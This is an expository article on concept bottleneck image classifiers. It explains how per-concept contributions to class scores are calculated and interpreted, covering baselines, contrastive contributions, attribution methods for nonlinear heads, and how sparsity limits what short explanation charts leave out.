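# Explaining an image classifier by concept contributions: single predictions and whole classes

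## How an image classifier can decide through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that computes its class scores from properties a person can name, such as "corrosion", "car" or "red head". It gives each of these properties, or concepts, a number for the image, and each class score is a weighted sum of these numbers. Since nothing else about the image enters the sum, anyone can read the largest terms as the reasons for the label. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) show these terms for a photograph from Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories. Their classifier labels it "junkyard", and the two concepts that contribute most are "corrosion" and "car". For a second junkyard photograph, the top two are "corrosion" and "tractor". Some concepts are less expected, such as "toaster", which appears for one of the two photographs and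 which Rao and colleagues attribute to the corroded surface.

### From pixels to a label

The photograph first passes through a large pretrained network, the backbone, which turns its pixels into a vector of numbers called features. Rao and colleagues use the image network from CLIP, which was trained alongside a text network so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP produces 1,024 features per image. A single feature seldom corresponds to anything a person could name.

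The concept layer then converts the features into concept activations, one number for each concept. With the ResNet-50 backbone, there are 8,192 activations. The layer is called a "bottleneck" because the rest of the classifier receives information about the image only through it.

The last layer is the linear head. For each class $k$ it computes

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_{kj}\, c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the activation of concept $j$ on this image, and $M$ is the number of concepts. The weight $w_{kj}$ sets how strongly concept $j$ counts for or against class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant for the class. The result $z_k$ is the logit, or raw score, of class $k$. The weights and constants are the same for every image, but the activations vary. The contribution of concept $j$ to class $k$ is the product $w_{kj} c_j$, apart from some choices about what counts as zero.

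A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}$$

The class with the highest logit therefore has the highest probability, and a class whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable.

Most designs use a linear head, but the head can also be nonlinear. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) replace each weight with a learned curve. The class score is still a sum of one term per concept, but each term is a curve value instead of weight times activation.

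### Where the concept layer comes from

The oldest method is to have people label the concepts. Classifiers of this kind existed by 2009, for faces and for animals, and lost ground to neural networks that went straight from pixels to label. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea and gave it its present name. They take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to have as many units as there are concepts, and train those units to match the human labels. Their bird classifier learned from a dataset of 11,788 photographs covering 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and used a single linear layer to get from attributes to species. In its best version it misidentified 19.9% of the test birds, against 17.5% for a standard network trained without the attributes. On knee x-rays, with ten variables that radiologists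 grade, the concept model did slightly better than the standard one. (The head for the x-rays was a small three-layer network, and such a head offers no separate term per concept to read off.)

Labels of this sort are expensive, and they can be less specific to each image than they look. The annotations of individual birds were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority attributes of its species. A crow was therefore labeled as black-winged in training even if the photograph didn't show its wings.

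Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) removed the need for human labels in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their Label-free CBM starts from a written list of concepts. To make the list, they asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognizing each class, the things people most commonly see around it, and its superclasses. In one run on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, filtering cut the list from 177 phrases to 142. It removed phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too close to a class name (such as "a cat" and "truck driver"), near-duplicates, and phrases that CLIP hardly detected in the training images, such as "a mechanic".

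To get activations for the surviving phrases, Oikarinen and colleagues first use CLIP to score how similar each phrase is to each training image. They then train a linear map from the backbone's features to the concept layer, so that each unit's activations across the images follow CLIP's scores for its phrase. The measure of agreement standardizes both sets of scores and cubes them before comparing, which gives the most weight to strongly matching images. They drop units that still track their phrase poorly on held-out images, and this last filter removed "a coffee mug" from the CIFAR-10 list. The backbone can be any network, since CLIP only supplies the targets. The concept layer and head are both linear, so together they amount to a single linear map of the features, and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that this causes problems for the concept names.

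Both methods fix the list of concepts first, but the backbone may not be able to detect everything on it. Rao and colleagues reverse the order in DN-CBM (for "Discover-then-Name"), the source of the junkyard example. They first look for directions that CLIP's features already contain, then look for words to name them.

The tool for the search is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a feature vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Write $a$ for the CLIP features of an image. The SAE computes activations $c = \max(0, W_E^{\top} a)$, where $W_E$ is a matrix of learned weights and the maximum sets every negative entry to zero. It then rebuilds the features as $\hat a = \sum_j c_j p_j$, where $p_j$ is the dictionary vector of unit $j$. Training minimizes

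$$\lVert \hat a - a \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j c_j$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstructions. The second penalizes activity, with a strength $\lambda_1$ that the experimenter chooses, so that most activations are zero on any one image. Rao and colleagues train the SAE on CC3M, a large collection of captioned web images, without using the captions or any class labels. They acknowledge that sparsity does not guarantee units that people can interpret, but report that the units in their experiments were often interpretable.

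In the second step, Rao and colleagues name the SAE units. They run the 20,000 most frequent English words through CLIP's text network and give each unit the word whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the unit's dictionary vector, as measured by cosine similarity. (The printed formula has arg min, which would select the least similar word, but the surrounding text makes clear that they mean the most similar one.) In the third step, they freeze the SAE and train a separate linear head for each dataset, including Places365 and ImageNet, which has a thousand object classes. These heads have no constant, so $b_k = 0$ throughout.

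DN-CBM loses very little accuracy by classifying through concepts. With the ResNet-50 backbone, it classifies 53.5% of Places365 images correctly, against 53.4% for a linear classifier placed directly on the CLIP features. On ImageNet, the figures are 72.9% and 73.3%. But the concept names play no part in the calculation, so shuffling all 8,192 words among the units would leave every prediction unchanged. For this reason, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, do not use the SAE layer as the bottleneck. They treat each name as a hypothesis, have a multimodal language model mark whether the named thing is present in up to about 1,000 images per concept, and train a new concept layer on those marks.

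### Why most of the weights are zero

In the ImageNet version of Label-free CBM, the head connects 4,505 concepts to 1,000 classes, so it has about 4.5 million weights. Oikarinen and colleagues penalize the size of the weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero, and tune the penalty until each class has between 25 and 35 nonzero weights. This leaves 34,550 nonzero weights in the ImageNet model, less than 1% of the total.

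They also trained the head without the penalty, and it was more accurate: 74.1% instead of 72.0% on ImageNet, and 48.3% instead of 43.7% on Places365. The bird dataset was the only one where this dense head was no more accurate. But the dense head doesn't give a readable explanation. For one photograph of a poodle, the winning logit is 25.29, and the ten largest contributions account for almost none of it. The other 4,512 terms, each small, make up the rest. The contributions still add up exactly to the logit, but no short list of them would explain much of the decision.

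Concept activations can also be sparse. In DN-CBM, the SAE leaves most concepts at zero on a given image, and a concept with zero activation contributes nothing, whatever its weight. Rao and colleagues also penalize the head's weights, but they choose the penalty's strength by validation accuracy from a range that includes zero, so DN-CBM, unlike Label-free CBM, has no fixed limit on concepts per class. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) makes only the activations sparse. It rewrites each image's CLIP vector as a sum of a limited number of concept vectors and leaves the class weights dense.

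### A design from 2026

A dictionary of 8,192 concepts is more than anyone will check by hand, and a task with ten classes hardly needs that many. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026), which shares two authors with DN-CBM, starts from an SAE dictionary and keeps only a small part of it.

They first train an opaque classifier, the teacher, on the backbone's features. They then build the concept set one concept at a time. In each round, they fit the current concepts to the teacher's outputs and select the images where the fit is worst. In those images, they look for patches that matter to the teacher's output but not to the concept model's. They take the SAE concepts most active in these patches as candidates and add the one that best accounts for the remaining error. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, for example, round 11 added a concept for toothed chains, which helped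 with chainsaws, and round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls. The concepts are named only at the end, when there are few enough for an automated agent to test each proposed name on edited images and for a person to review the results.

Stammer and colleagues also train the head on incomplete lists, cutting them off at random points so that the first few concepts alone give a usable prediction. At test time the classifier can stop as soon as it reaches a set confidence. It passes 90% after two concepts for a photograph of a gorilla, but needs 14 to reach 95% for a difficult picture of an ice bear.

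Across six image datasets, the selected sets average 145 concepts. On five of the six, the method uses 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the whole dictionary, and its accuracy mostly matches the teacher's. The exception is a set of skin-lesion images, where the method needs hundreds of concepts. DN-CBM uses about ten times as many there and comes closer to its own black-box reference. These tasks have at most 102 classes, so it is not yet known whether the reduction holds for all of ImageNet or Places365. Stammer and colleagues also acknowledge that their selection rewards agreement with the teacher. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, such as the background, the concept model will reproduce it.

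### One label, two questions

With any of these designs, one can ask why this photograph got the label "junkyard", or what usually leads the classifier to give that label.

A local explanation addresses the first. It ranks the concepts by their contribution to the prediction for a single image, as in the pair of junkyard photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues give another example, a bird that their model correctly labels "Red headed Woodpecker". The concept "a red head" contributes most, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also adds to the score.

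A class-level explanation, which most papers call "global", shows which concepts contribute to a class as a whole. Rao and colleagues average each concept's contribution over all validation images of a class and list the concepts with the highest averages. For "cliff" the list includes "rocks" and "canyon", but also "gibraltar", presumably because CLIP has learned to associate it with cliffs. Oikarinen and colleagues examine the weights instead. In their ImageNet model, "citrus fruit" has a large weight for both "orange" and "lemon", and the colour concepts distinguish the two classes. Weights don't reflect how often a concept is active, so the two methods can produce different lists.

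A person who disputes one decision needs the local explanation, while someone who suspects that a classifier relies on background scenery throughout a class will want the class-level one. Neither can replace the other. The two junkyard photographs differ in their second concept, "car" in one and "tractor" in the other, so any single list of the top two concepts for "junkyard" is wrong about at least one of them.

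## What a concept contribution is and how it is calculated

A concept's contribution is the part of a class's logit that comes from that concept on one image. With a linear head, the contribution of concept $j$ to class $k$ is $w_{kj} c_j$, the concept's weight for that class times its activation. The activation measures how strongly the concept layer detects the concept in the image, and the weight sets how far one unit of activation moves the class's logit. Even a strongly detected concept contributes nothing to a class if its weight for that class is zero.

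Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, warn against ranking concepts by activation alone, since a concept's weight can greatly increase or reduce its effect on the class score. They call the weight the concept's "global importance" for a class, and the product of weight and activation its "local importance" for an image.

A constructed example makes the difference concrete. A classifier has two classes, junkyard and car park, and three concepts, and its head has no constants. For one photograph it computes the following:

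| Concept | Activation | Junkyard weight | Contribution to junkyard | Car park weight | Contribution to car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corrosion | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| car | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| tractor | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Logit** | | | **3.5** | | **0.2** |

The classifier chooses junkyard with a probability of about 96%. "Tractor" has a larger junkyard weight than "car", but the photograph shows no tractor, so "tractor" contributes nothing. The ranked explanation for junkyard is "corrosion", which contributes 3.0, then "car", which contributes 0.5.

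The second item is misleading if the reader wants to know why the label is junkyard and not car park. The car adds 0.5 to junkyard, but it adds 1.2 to car park. The contrastive contribution subtracts one from the other:

$$w_{kj}c_j - w_{lj}c_j = (w_{kj} - w_{lj})\,c_j$$

For junkyard ($k$) against car park ($l$), the difference between a concept's contributions to the two logits is +4.0 for corrosion, −0.7 for the car and 0 for the tractor. These add up to 3.3, which is the difference between the logits and also the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Corrosion multiplies the odds of junkyard over car park by about 55, and the car halves them. So although the car makes the second-largest contribution to the junkyard logit, it is evidence for car park over junkyard.

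### What counts as zero

The product $w_{kj} c_j$ treats an activation of zero as no contribution. Any other baseline $r_j$ would work equally well arithmetically, because the logit can be rewritten as

$$z_k = \Big(b_k + \sum_j w_{kj} r_j\Big) + \sum_j w_{kj}(c_j - r_j)$$

The contributions are now $w_{kj}(c_j - r_j)$, and the rest of the logit is in the constant in the large brackets. Suppose the baseline is the average activations over the training images, which are 0.2 for corrosion, 2 for car and 0.1 for tractor. Corrosion then contributes 1.5 × (2 − 0.2) = 2.7 to junkyard, the car contributes 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5, and the missing tractor contributes −0.08. These sum to 2.12, and the other 1.38 of the logit is now part of the constant.

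The car now counts against junkyard, although neither the photograph nor the classifier has changed. The contribution is +0.5 relative to a photograph with no car and −0.5 relative to an average training photograph, which has more car than this one.

The problem remains when the explanation names a rival class. Relative to the average photograph, the car contributes −0.5 to junkyard and −1.2 to car park, so its contrastive contribution is +0.7, where it was −0.7 before. Both figures make sense, because having a car in the photograph favors car park, while having less car than usual favors junkyard. An explanation that shows only "car" with a signed bar leaves the reader to guess which comparison it makes.

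Label-free CBM uses the average. After training the concept layer, Oikarinen and colleagues standardize each activation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data, then multiply it by the weight. Dividing by the standard deviation does not change the contribution for a given classifier. If the car activation in the example has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardized activation is −2 and the matching weight is 0.25, which gives −0.5 again. However, the division does affect which classifier training produces, because the penalty applies to the rescaled weights.

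In their bar charts, a concept with a below-average activation appears with the word "NOT" in front of it. This is how the missing "rosy breast" could support the woodpecker label: a negative weight times a negative standardized activation is a positive contribution. Strictly, "NOT a rosy breast" means less of a rosy breast than in the average training image. (In their diagrams of the weights, the same "NOT" marks a negative weight, whatever the image shows.)

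The baseline also matters when someone edits an activation by hand. Oikarinen and colleagues corrected one ImageNet error by changing the activation of "a hat" from 2.70 to 0, which changed the prediction from "poke bonnet", a type of hat, to the correct "strainer". If the 2.70 is a standardized value, as their description of the layer suggests, then the edit set the concept to its ImageNet average rather than removing it.

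DN-CBM appears to use true zero as its baseline. In their appendix, Rao and colleagues describe training the linear heads on the SAE activations and mention no standardization. Since these activations are never negative, none can fall below the baseline. Every nonzero contribution therefore has the same sign as its weight, and the absence of a concept never counts for or against a class. In the constructed example, the missing tractor contributes 0, compared with −0.08 when the average is the baseline.

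A third option is to learn the baseline. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) measure how similar an image's features are to each concept vector, subtract an offset $o_j$ trained for each concept, and set negative values to zero. A linear head takes the resulting values as input. On ImageNet, an average of 21 of their 3,000 concepts remain active per image. In Label-free CBM, they count 4,238 of 4,521 concepts that influence the score of at least one class for a typical image, because activations are almost never exactly zero.

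Raw CLIP similarities need a correction of this kind. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) note that the similarity between an image and a concept phrase may typically vary only between about 0.1 and 0.3 over a dataset. If contributions were measured from a similarity of zero, a concept would appear to contribute to every image, even those that plainly lack it. Bénard and colleagues rescale each concept's scores so that the lowest training score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and they measure contributions from the lowest score.

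### What the predictions leave open

Even with an agreed baseline, the contribution to a single class contains an arbitrary amount. Add the same number $d_j$ to the weight of concept $j$ in every class. The logit of every class then changes by $d_j c_j$, and the softmax gives

$$\frac{e^{z_k + d_j c_j}}{\sum_l e^{z_l + d_j c_j}} = \frac{e^{d_j c_j}\, e^{z_k}}{e^{d_j c_j} \sum_l e^{z_l}} = p_k$$

Every probability stays the same on every possible image, but the contribution of concept $j$ to class $k$ changes from $w_{kj} c_j$ to $(w_{kj} + d_j)\,c_j$.

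In the constructed example, subtracting 1 from both weights for "car" changes them to −0.5 for junkyard and 0.2 for car park, and the logits to 2.5 and −0.8. The classifier behaves exactly as before, but the car's contribution to junkyard falls from 0.5 to −0.5. Adding 3 to both weights instead would raise that contribution to 3.5, above corrosion's. A suitable $d_j$ could put any active concept at the top of the list for junkyard without changing any prediction. The car's contrastive contribution is −0.7 in all of these versions, because $d_j$ cancels in the subtraction.

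Training settles the arbitrary amount, usually through the penalty on the weights. If the penalty is on their absolute size, it is smallest when the median weight of a concept across the classes is zero. The car weights of 0.5 and 1.2 have a total size of 1.7. Subtracting any number between 0.5 and 1.2 from both reduces the total to 0.7 without reducing accuracy, so training with this penalty would not have produced the weights in the table. It would have given the car a junkyard weight of zero or less. A penalty on the squared weights would instead make the average across the classes zero.

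This gives contributions in a sparse head a clearer meaning than they have in general. In the Label-free CBM for ImageNet, a concept has a nonzero weight in about eight of the 1,000 classes on average, and at most 69 of the 4,505 concepts could have nonzero weights in half the classes or more. The median weight is therefore zero for nearly every concept, and a contribution to one class is in effect a comparison with all the classes where the concept has zero weight. That comparison is reasonable but seldom the one a reader cares about. For example, "citrus fruit" will rank high in an explanation of "orange" even though it does little to separate oranges from lemons. In DN-CBM the penalty's strength may be zero, in which case the amount depends only on the starting weights and the details of the optimizer.

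One of two remedies is to name the rival class, usually the one with the second-highest logit, and report contrastive contributions. Oikarinen and colleagues worked with such a pair when they corrected errors by hand. To change a prediction from "cricket" to "grasshopper", they raised the weight of "a green color" for grasshopper and lowered it for cricket by the same amount. A concept's contrastive contribution depends on the rival, as it should. Suppose the classifier had a third class, farmyard, with a weight of 0.1 for "car". The car would then count for junkyard when the rival is farmyard (+0.4) and against it when the rival is car park (−0.7).

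The other remedy is to center the weights, by subtracting from each one the average weight of that concept over all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde w_{kj} = w_{kj} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} w_{lj}$$

Any $d_j$ shifts the weight and the average equally, so centering cancels it. With two classes, the average for "car" is 0.85, and the concept's centered contribution to junkyard is −0.35. Centering gives one list per prediction and doesn't require choosing a class to compare against, but the list depends on which other classes the classifier has. Adding farmyard as a third class lowers the average to 0.6 and changes the contribution of "car" to −0.1.

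The softmax lets us add $d_j$ without changing the probabilities, but some classifiers don't use one. Bénard and colleagues fit a separate yes-or-no model for each class, so each logit is the log-odds of that class against everything else. Adding to that logit changes the probability, so a concept's contribution to one class has a definite size even without a comparison to another class.

The predictions determine the differences between classes only if no concept's activation is a fixed combination of the others. If a fourth concept, "rust", always had the same activation as "corrosion", the head could divide the junkyard weight of 1.5 between the two in any proportion without changing the predictions. Label-free CBM on ImageNet has this problem because its 4,505 activations are all linear combinations of the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. Here, too, the penalty determines which of the possible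 weights the head learns. Schrodi and colleagues found that sparse weights made their classifier rely too heavily on single concepts, so they switched off concepts at random during training, which spreads the weight over more of them.

### Heads that are not linear

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare three ways to calculate a concept's contribution. Insertion starts with all concepts at zero, switches one on, and records the change in the output. Removal starts with all activations in place, sets one to zero, and records the change. The third method multiplies each activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Kůr and colleagues prove that for a linear head, with or without a constant, all three give the concept's weight times its activation. These contributions,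 plus the output when every concept is zero, sum exactly to the logit, a property they call attribution completeness.

The concept contributions and the output with all concepts at zero add up to the full output for logits, but generally not for probabilities, because the softmax is not linear. Removing corrosion from the constructed photograph lowers the probability of junkyard from 0.964 to 0.332, so corrosion contributes 0.633. Removing the car raises the probability to 0.982, so the car contributes −0.018. With all concepts at zero, the probability is 0.5. The two contributions and this 0.5 add up to about 1.12, which is above the maximum probability of 1.

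A head that combines concepts causes the same trouble for the logit itself. Suppose the junkyard logit were

$$z = 1.5\,c_{\text{corrosion}} + 0.5\,c_{\text{car}} + c_{\text{corrosion}}\, c_{\text{car}}$$

so that a rusty car counts for more than rust and a car separately. The photograph, with activations 2 and 1, now gets 3.0 + 0.5 + 2.0 = 5.5. Both concepts are needed for the last 2.0, and each method divides it differently:

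| Method | Corrosion | Car | Other terms | Total (logit is 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 3.0 | 0.5 | none | 3.5 |
| Removal | 5.0 | 2.5 | none | 7.5 |
| Gradient times activation | 5.0 | 2.5 | none | 7.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.0 | 1.5 | none | 5.5 |
| Shapley values | 4.0 | 1.5 | none | 5.5 |
| Hoeffding decomposition | 6.3 | −0.7 | −1.8 joint, 1.7 constant | 5.5 |

Insertion gives the joint 2.0 to neither concept, so its total is too low. Removal gives it to both, because removing either the rust or the car eliminates it, so its total is too high. Kůr and colleagues prove a limit on the size of such errors. If the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of change in the activations, the total for one image is off by at most $M$ times the squared length of its activation vector. In the example, the limit is 1 × (2² + 1²) = 5, and the actual error is 2. In their tests on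 concepts extracted from a ResNet-50, the limit was hundreds to thousands of times the measured error when the path from concepts to logit was not linear, so it can't be used to check whether a particular set of contributions nearly adds up.

**Integrated gradients** average the gradient along the path from the baseline to the actual activations, instead of taking it only at the end, and multiply that average by the change in activation. As the photograph's activations grow together from zero to their full size, the gradient for corrosion rises from 1.5 to 2.5. Its average is 2, and multiplying by the corrosion activation of 2 gives a contribution of 4.0. The contributions sum to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline, as long as the method treats every concept as a separate input.

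That condition fails in the best-known version for concepts, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity, from Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*. It is meant for ordinary networks without a concept layer. For each concept, a linear classifier learns to separate example images that have the concept from images that lack it, using the network's features at some layer. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector $v_C$. With features $a$, baseline $a'$ and the rest of the network written as $h_k$, the contribution of concept $C$ to class $k$ is

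$$\mathrm{ICS}_C = (a - a')^{\top} v_C \int_0^1 v_C^{\top}\, \nabla h_k\big(a' + \alpha (a - a')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The first factor measures how far the image lies from the baseline in the direction of the concept, and the integral is the average gradient in that direction. Schrouff and colleagues state that these values do not satisfy completeness. Under this formula, the values would sum to the change in output only if the concept vectors formed a full set of directions at right angles to each other. The sum counts the same movement twice when two concepts are near-synonyms, and it omits movement in directions that no concept represents.

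The baseline matters here too. Schrouff and colleagues try black and white images, points where the network is undecided, and a "concept-forgetting" baseline that subtracts some amount of $v_C$ from the features. With the concept-forgetting baseline, the formula reduces to the change in output when that amount of the concept is removed. With an undecided baseline, in the last layer of a two-class network, they derive that a concept's value is the output's distance from 0.5 times the squared cosine of the angle between the concept vector and the weights. Because that cosine does not depend on the image, every photograph gets the same ranking of concepts in this setting, and the values cannot serve as a local explanation.

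The plain gradient can be large for a concept that played no part in the prediction, and the integral corrects this. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horizontal from vertical bars that were red or green, with colour irrelevant to the task. An older method, which counts how often the gradient points towards a concept, found colour significant in two of the three layers, but Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity did not.

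A concept's **Shapley value** is the average amount it adds to the output when the concepts are switched on one at a time from the baseline, taken over all possible orders. Corrosion adds 3.0 if it comes before the car and 5.0 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 4.0. In every order the additions sum to the full change in output, so the Shapley values do too. Integrated gradients give the same values in this example, but the two methods would differ if the last term were corrosion times the square of car. Integrated gradients would then assign two thirds of that term to the car, and Shapley values would assign half. $M$ concepts form $2^M$ combinations, so with thousands of concepts one can only sample them. Shapley values can also divide up a quantity other than a logit. ConceptSHAP, as Kůr and colleagues describe it, divides up a score for how well the whole set of concepts accounts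 for a classifier, so its values add up to that score and not to any one image's output.

### Curves instead of weights

Insertion, removal, integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree only where concepts act jointly. If the head is a sum of one curve per concept, as in the design by Moreau and colleagues, all four give the same contribution, which is the curve's height at the image's activation minus its height at the baseline. Gradient times activation still differs, because it gives zero wherever a curve is flat, regardless of the curve's height there. Hoeffding CBMs, designed by Bénard and colleagues, build such a sum from a classifier that did not originally have that form.

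The method starts with CLIP similarities between images and a written list of concepts. For each class, it fits a large set of decision trees to these similarities to predict whether an image belongs to the class. It then splits the resulting logit into a constant, a function of each single concept, a function of each pair, and so on. Many such splits exist, but the Hoeffding decomposition requires each function to average to zero when any smaller selection of its concepts is held fixed and the others vary as they do in the data. A function of two concepts then contains nothing that functions of single concepts could express. Bénard and colleagues prove that exactly one decomposition meets this requirement, and its parts sum to the logit.

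The last row of the table above is an example, assuming that corrosion and car vary independently around their training means of 0.2 and 2. The constant, 1.7, is the average logit. Since the average car activation is 2, each unit of corrosion adds 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 to the logit on average. This photograph has 1.8 units more corrosion than the mean, so corrosion contributes 3.5 × 1.8 = 6.3. The car contributes −0.7. The joint term of −1.8 is a correction, because the 6.3 was calculated with the average car activation and this photograph's is lower. The contributions depend on the training images as well as the classifier, so the same trees would yield different ones with a different mix of photographs.

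The proof assumes that every combination of concept scores within their ranges is possible. Two near-synonyms whose scores always move together would violate this assumption, which Bénard and colleagues call mild.

In their classification experiments, Bénard and colleagues keep only single-concept functions, for a few concepts per class. They force most of these curves to only rise or only fall, then shift each one to be zero at the concept's lowest training score. The classifier is the sum of these curves, so its contributions add up exactly. For a satellite photograph of a highway, the concept "natural and organic growth patterns" contributes −4.70 to the highway logit. On images of other classes, its contribution can fall to about −9. The typical curve is flat at low scores, changes sharply around some threshold, and is flat again at high scores, whereas a weight would give a straight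 line.

The list of reasons can be shortened to a small set of concepts that is sufficient for the prediction, meaning the label would stay the same even if all other concepts took their least favorable values. The calculation is contrastive because it uses the difference between the winning class and each rival. For the highway photograph, four concepts suffice, including "on-ramps and off-ramps" and, less obviously, "docks, piers, and marinas".

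The curves help most when the classifier is limited to a few concepts. With an average of five per class on ImageNet, Hoeffding CBMs reach 60.5% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for a linear head on the same concepts. With ten, the accuracies are 66.9% and 62.1%. On the dataset of 200 bird species, which has about 30 images per class, the linear head is slightly more accurate at both settings.

### Which model the parts add up to

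Contributions can be complete and still describe a model other than the one being explained. A concept bottleneck model avoids this because it computes its class scores only from the concept layer. In DN-CBM, the head takes the SAE's activations directly as input, so the SAE's errors in reconstructing the CLIP features do not affect how accurately the contributions account for the prediction.

When someone extracts concepts from a finished network to explain it, however, the contributions may not sum to the network's original output. The usual procedure rewrites the network's features in terms of concepts, rebuilds the features from these, and passes the rebuilt features through the rest of the network. The contributions then sum to the output for the rebuilt features. Kůr and colleagues show that the total error is at most the difference between the original and rebuilt outputs plus any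 gap between the rebuilt output and the sum of the contributions. In their ResNet-50 experiments with linear reconstructions, this gap was zero up to rounding, so the entire error came from the difference between the two outputs.

They distinguish this from what they call model completeness, which means that the concepts retain enough information for the best possible head to recover the network's output. A set of concepts can be complete in this sense even if a particular reconstruction is poor. The distinction made little difference in their experiments, where fitting new heads to the concepts reduced the error by at most about 9%.

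The same gap appears when Bénard and colleagues use their method to explain a separate network that finds vehicles, aircraft and boats in satellite images. They train a Hoeffding CBM to reproduce the detector's logits. For one detected car, only a few pixels in size, the main positive contributions come from the road around it and from "white blurry shape on darker background". With an average of five concepts per class, the Hoeffding CBM accounts for 76%, 72% and 65% of the variance in the detector's three logits, compared with 41%, 52% and 40% for a linear head. In both cases the contributions sum exactly to the imitation's logit but leave the remaining variance in the detector's own logits unexplained.

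## When contributions justify one prediction

When "corrosion" contributes most to a photograph's "junkyard" score, it is tempting to conclude that the classifier chose "junkyard" because the photograph shows corrosion. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The contributions add up to the class score.
2. The few concepts in the explanation carry most of that score.
3. These concepts favor the predicted class over its nearest rival.
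4. Each concept's activation is right for this image.

Readers can use arithmetic to check whether the contributions add up to the score, how much of the score a chart covers, and which class it favors, but they have to look at the photograph to check whether the concept activations are right.

### Whether the parts add up

With a linear head, the products of weight and activation, plus the constant, add up to the logit exactly, but only if the activation in each product is the number that the head receives. In the design by Schrodi and colleagues, the classifier subtracts a learned offset from each concept's similarity score before passing it to the head, but their formula for a contribution multiplies the weight by the original score. If a concept has a weight of 0.36, a similarity of 2.45 and an offset of 0.5, the formula gives 0.88, but the concept adds only 0.36 × 1.95 = 0.70 to the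 logit. A chart based on the formula exaggerates the contribution of every active concept with an offset above zero, and its bars won't sum to the logit.

### How much a short chart leaves out

Even if all the contributions add up, a chart usually shows only the largest five or ten. Suppose a class score depends on 50 concepts. That is a realistic number: Bénard and colleagues cite a concept model for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 whose head has about 500 nonzero weights, or 50 per class. Let the five largest contributions be 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and let each of the other 45 be 0.2. With no constant, the logit is

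$$z = 4.0 + 45 \times 0.2 = 13.0$$

A chart of the top five contributions accounts for only 4.0 of the logit's 13.0, or 31%, even though each bar shown is at least three times as long as any bar left out.

The concepts left off the chart can also decide the label. Suppose the class with the second-highest logit has the same five large contributions but only 0.15 from each of the other 45 concepts. Its logit is 10.75, which is 2.25 lower than the predicted class's. The 45 concepts left off the chart account for all of that difference, which makes the predicted class about 9.5 times as probable.

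Contributions of opposite sign can hide the problem. If 22 of the 45 small contributions are −0.2 instead of +0.2, they nearly cancel the other 23. The logit falls to 4.2, and the five bars seem to cover 95% of it, but they make up only 31% of the total absolute contribution. An explanation should therefore report, next to its bars, the sum of the contributions it omits and their share of the total absolute contribution.

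Oikarinen and colleagues report the sum of the contributions from concepts that their chart doesn't name. It appears as one long bar in their chart for the poodle photograph, where the classifier with the dense head mistook a toy poodle for a miniature poodle with 96% confidence. They estimate that the top five concepts explain a few percent of a decision with this dense head, and often 60–70% with their sparse one. Even with the sparse head, a five-bar chart typically omits about a third of the decision.

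### Limiting the number of concepts

Instead of shortening the chart, one can shorten the calculation. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, propose measuring a classifier by its number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class. With $K$ classes and $M$ concepts,

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{w_{kj} \neq 0\}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a nonzero weight and 0 otherwise. The ImageNet version of Label-free CBM has an NEC of about 35.

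Srivastava and colleagues train their VLG-CBM model to an NEC of 5, meaning an average of five nonzero weights per class, which they consider few enough for a person to inspect. They start with a penalty strong enough to leave very few nonzero weights and relax it until the average is close to five. Then they delete the smallest weights until it is exactly five. A chart with five bars can then show every contribution to a typical class's logit except the constant. Some classes may have more than five nonzero weights, since NEC is an average.

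To test how much the usual top-five chart leaves out, Srivastava and colleagues took classifiers for the 200 bird species and deleted all but the five largest weights of each class. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, compared with 49% for Label-free CBM and, for two designs that score concept phrases with CLIP, 81% for LaBo and 98% for LM4CV. VLG-CBM's figure is low largely because its classes had only about five weights each to begin with. The other figures don't exactly measure what a chart omits, because the experiment kept the largest weights of each class, while a chart shows the largest contributions for each image. A concept with a modest weight can rank high on an image where it is very active. Still, if half the predictions depend on weights outside the top five, a five-bar chart can hardly explain them fully.

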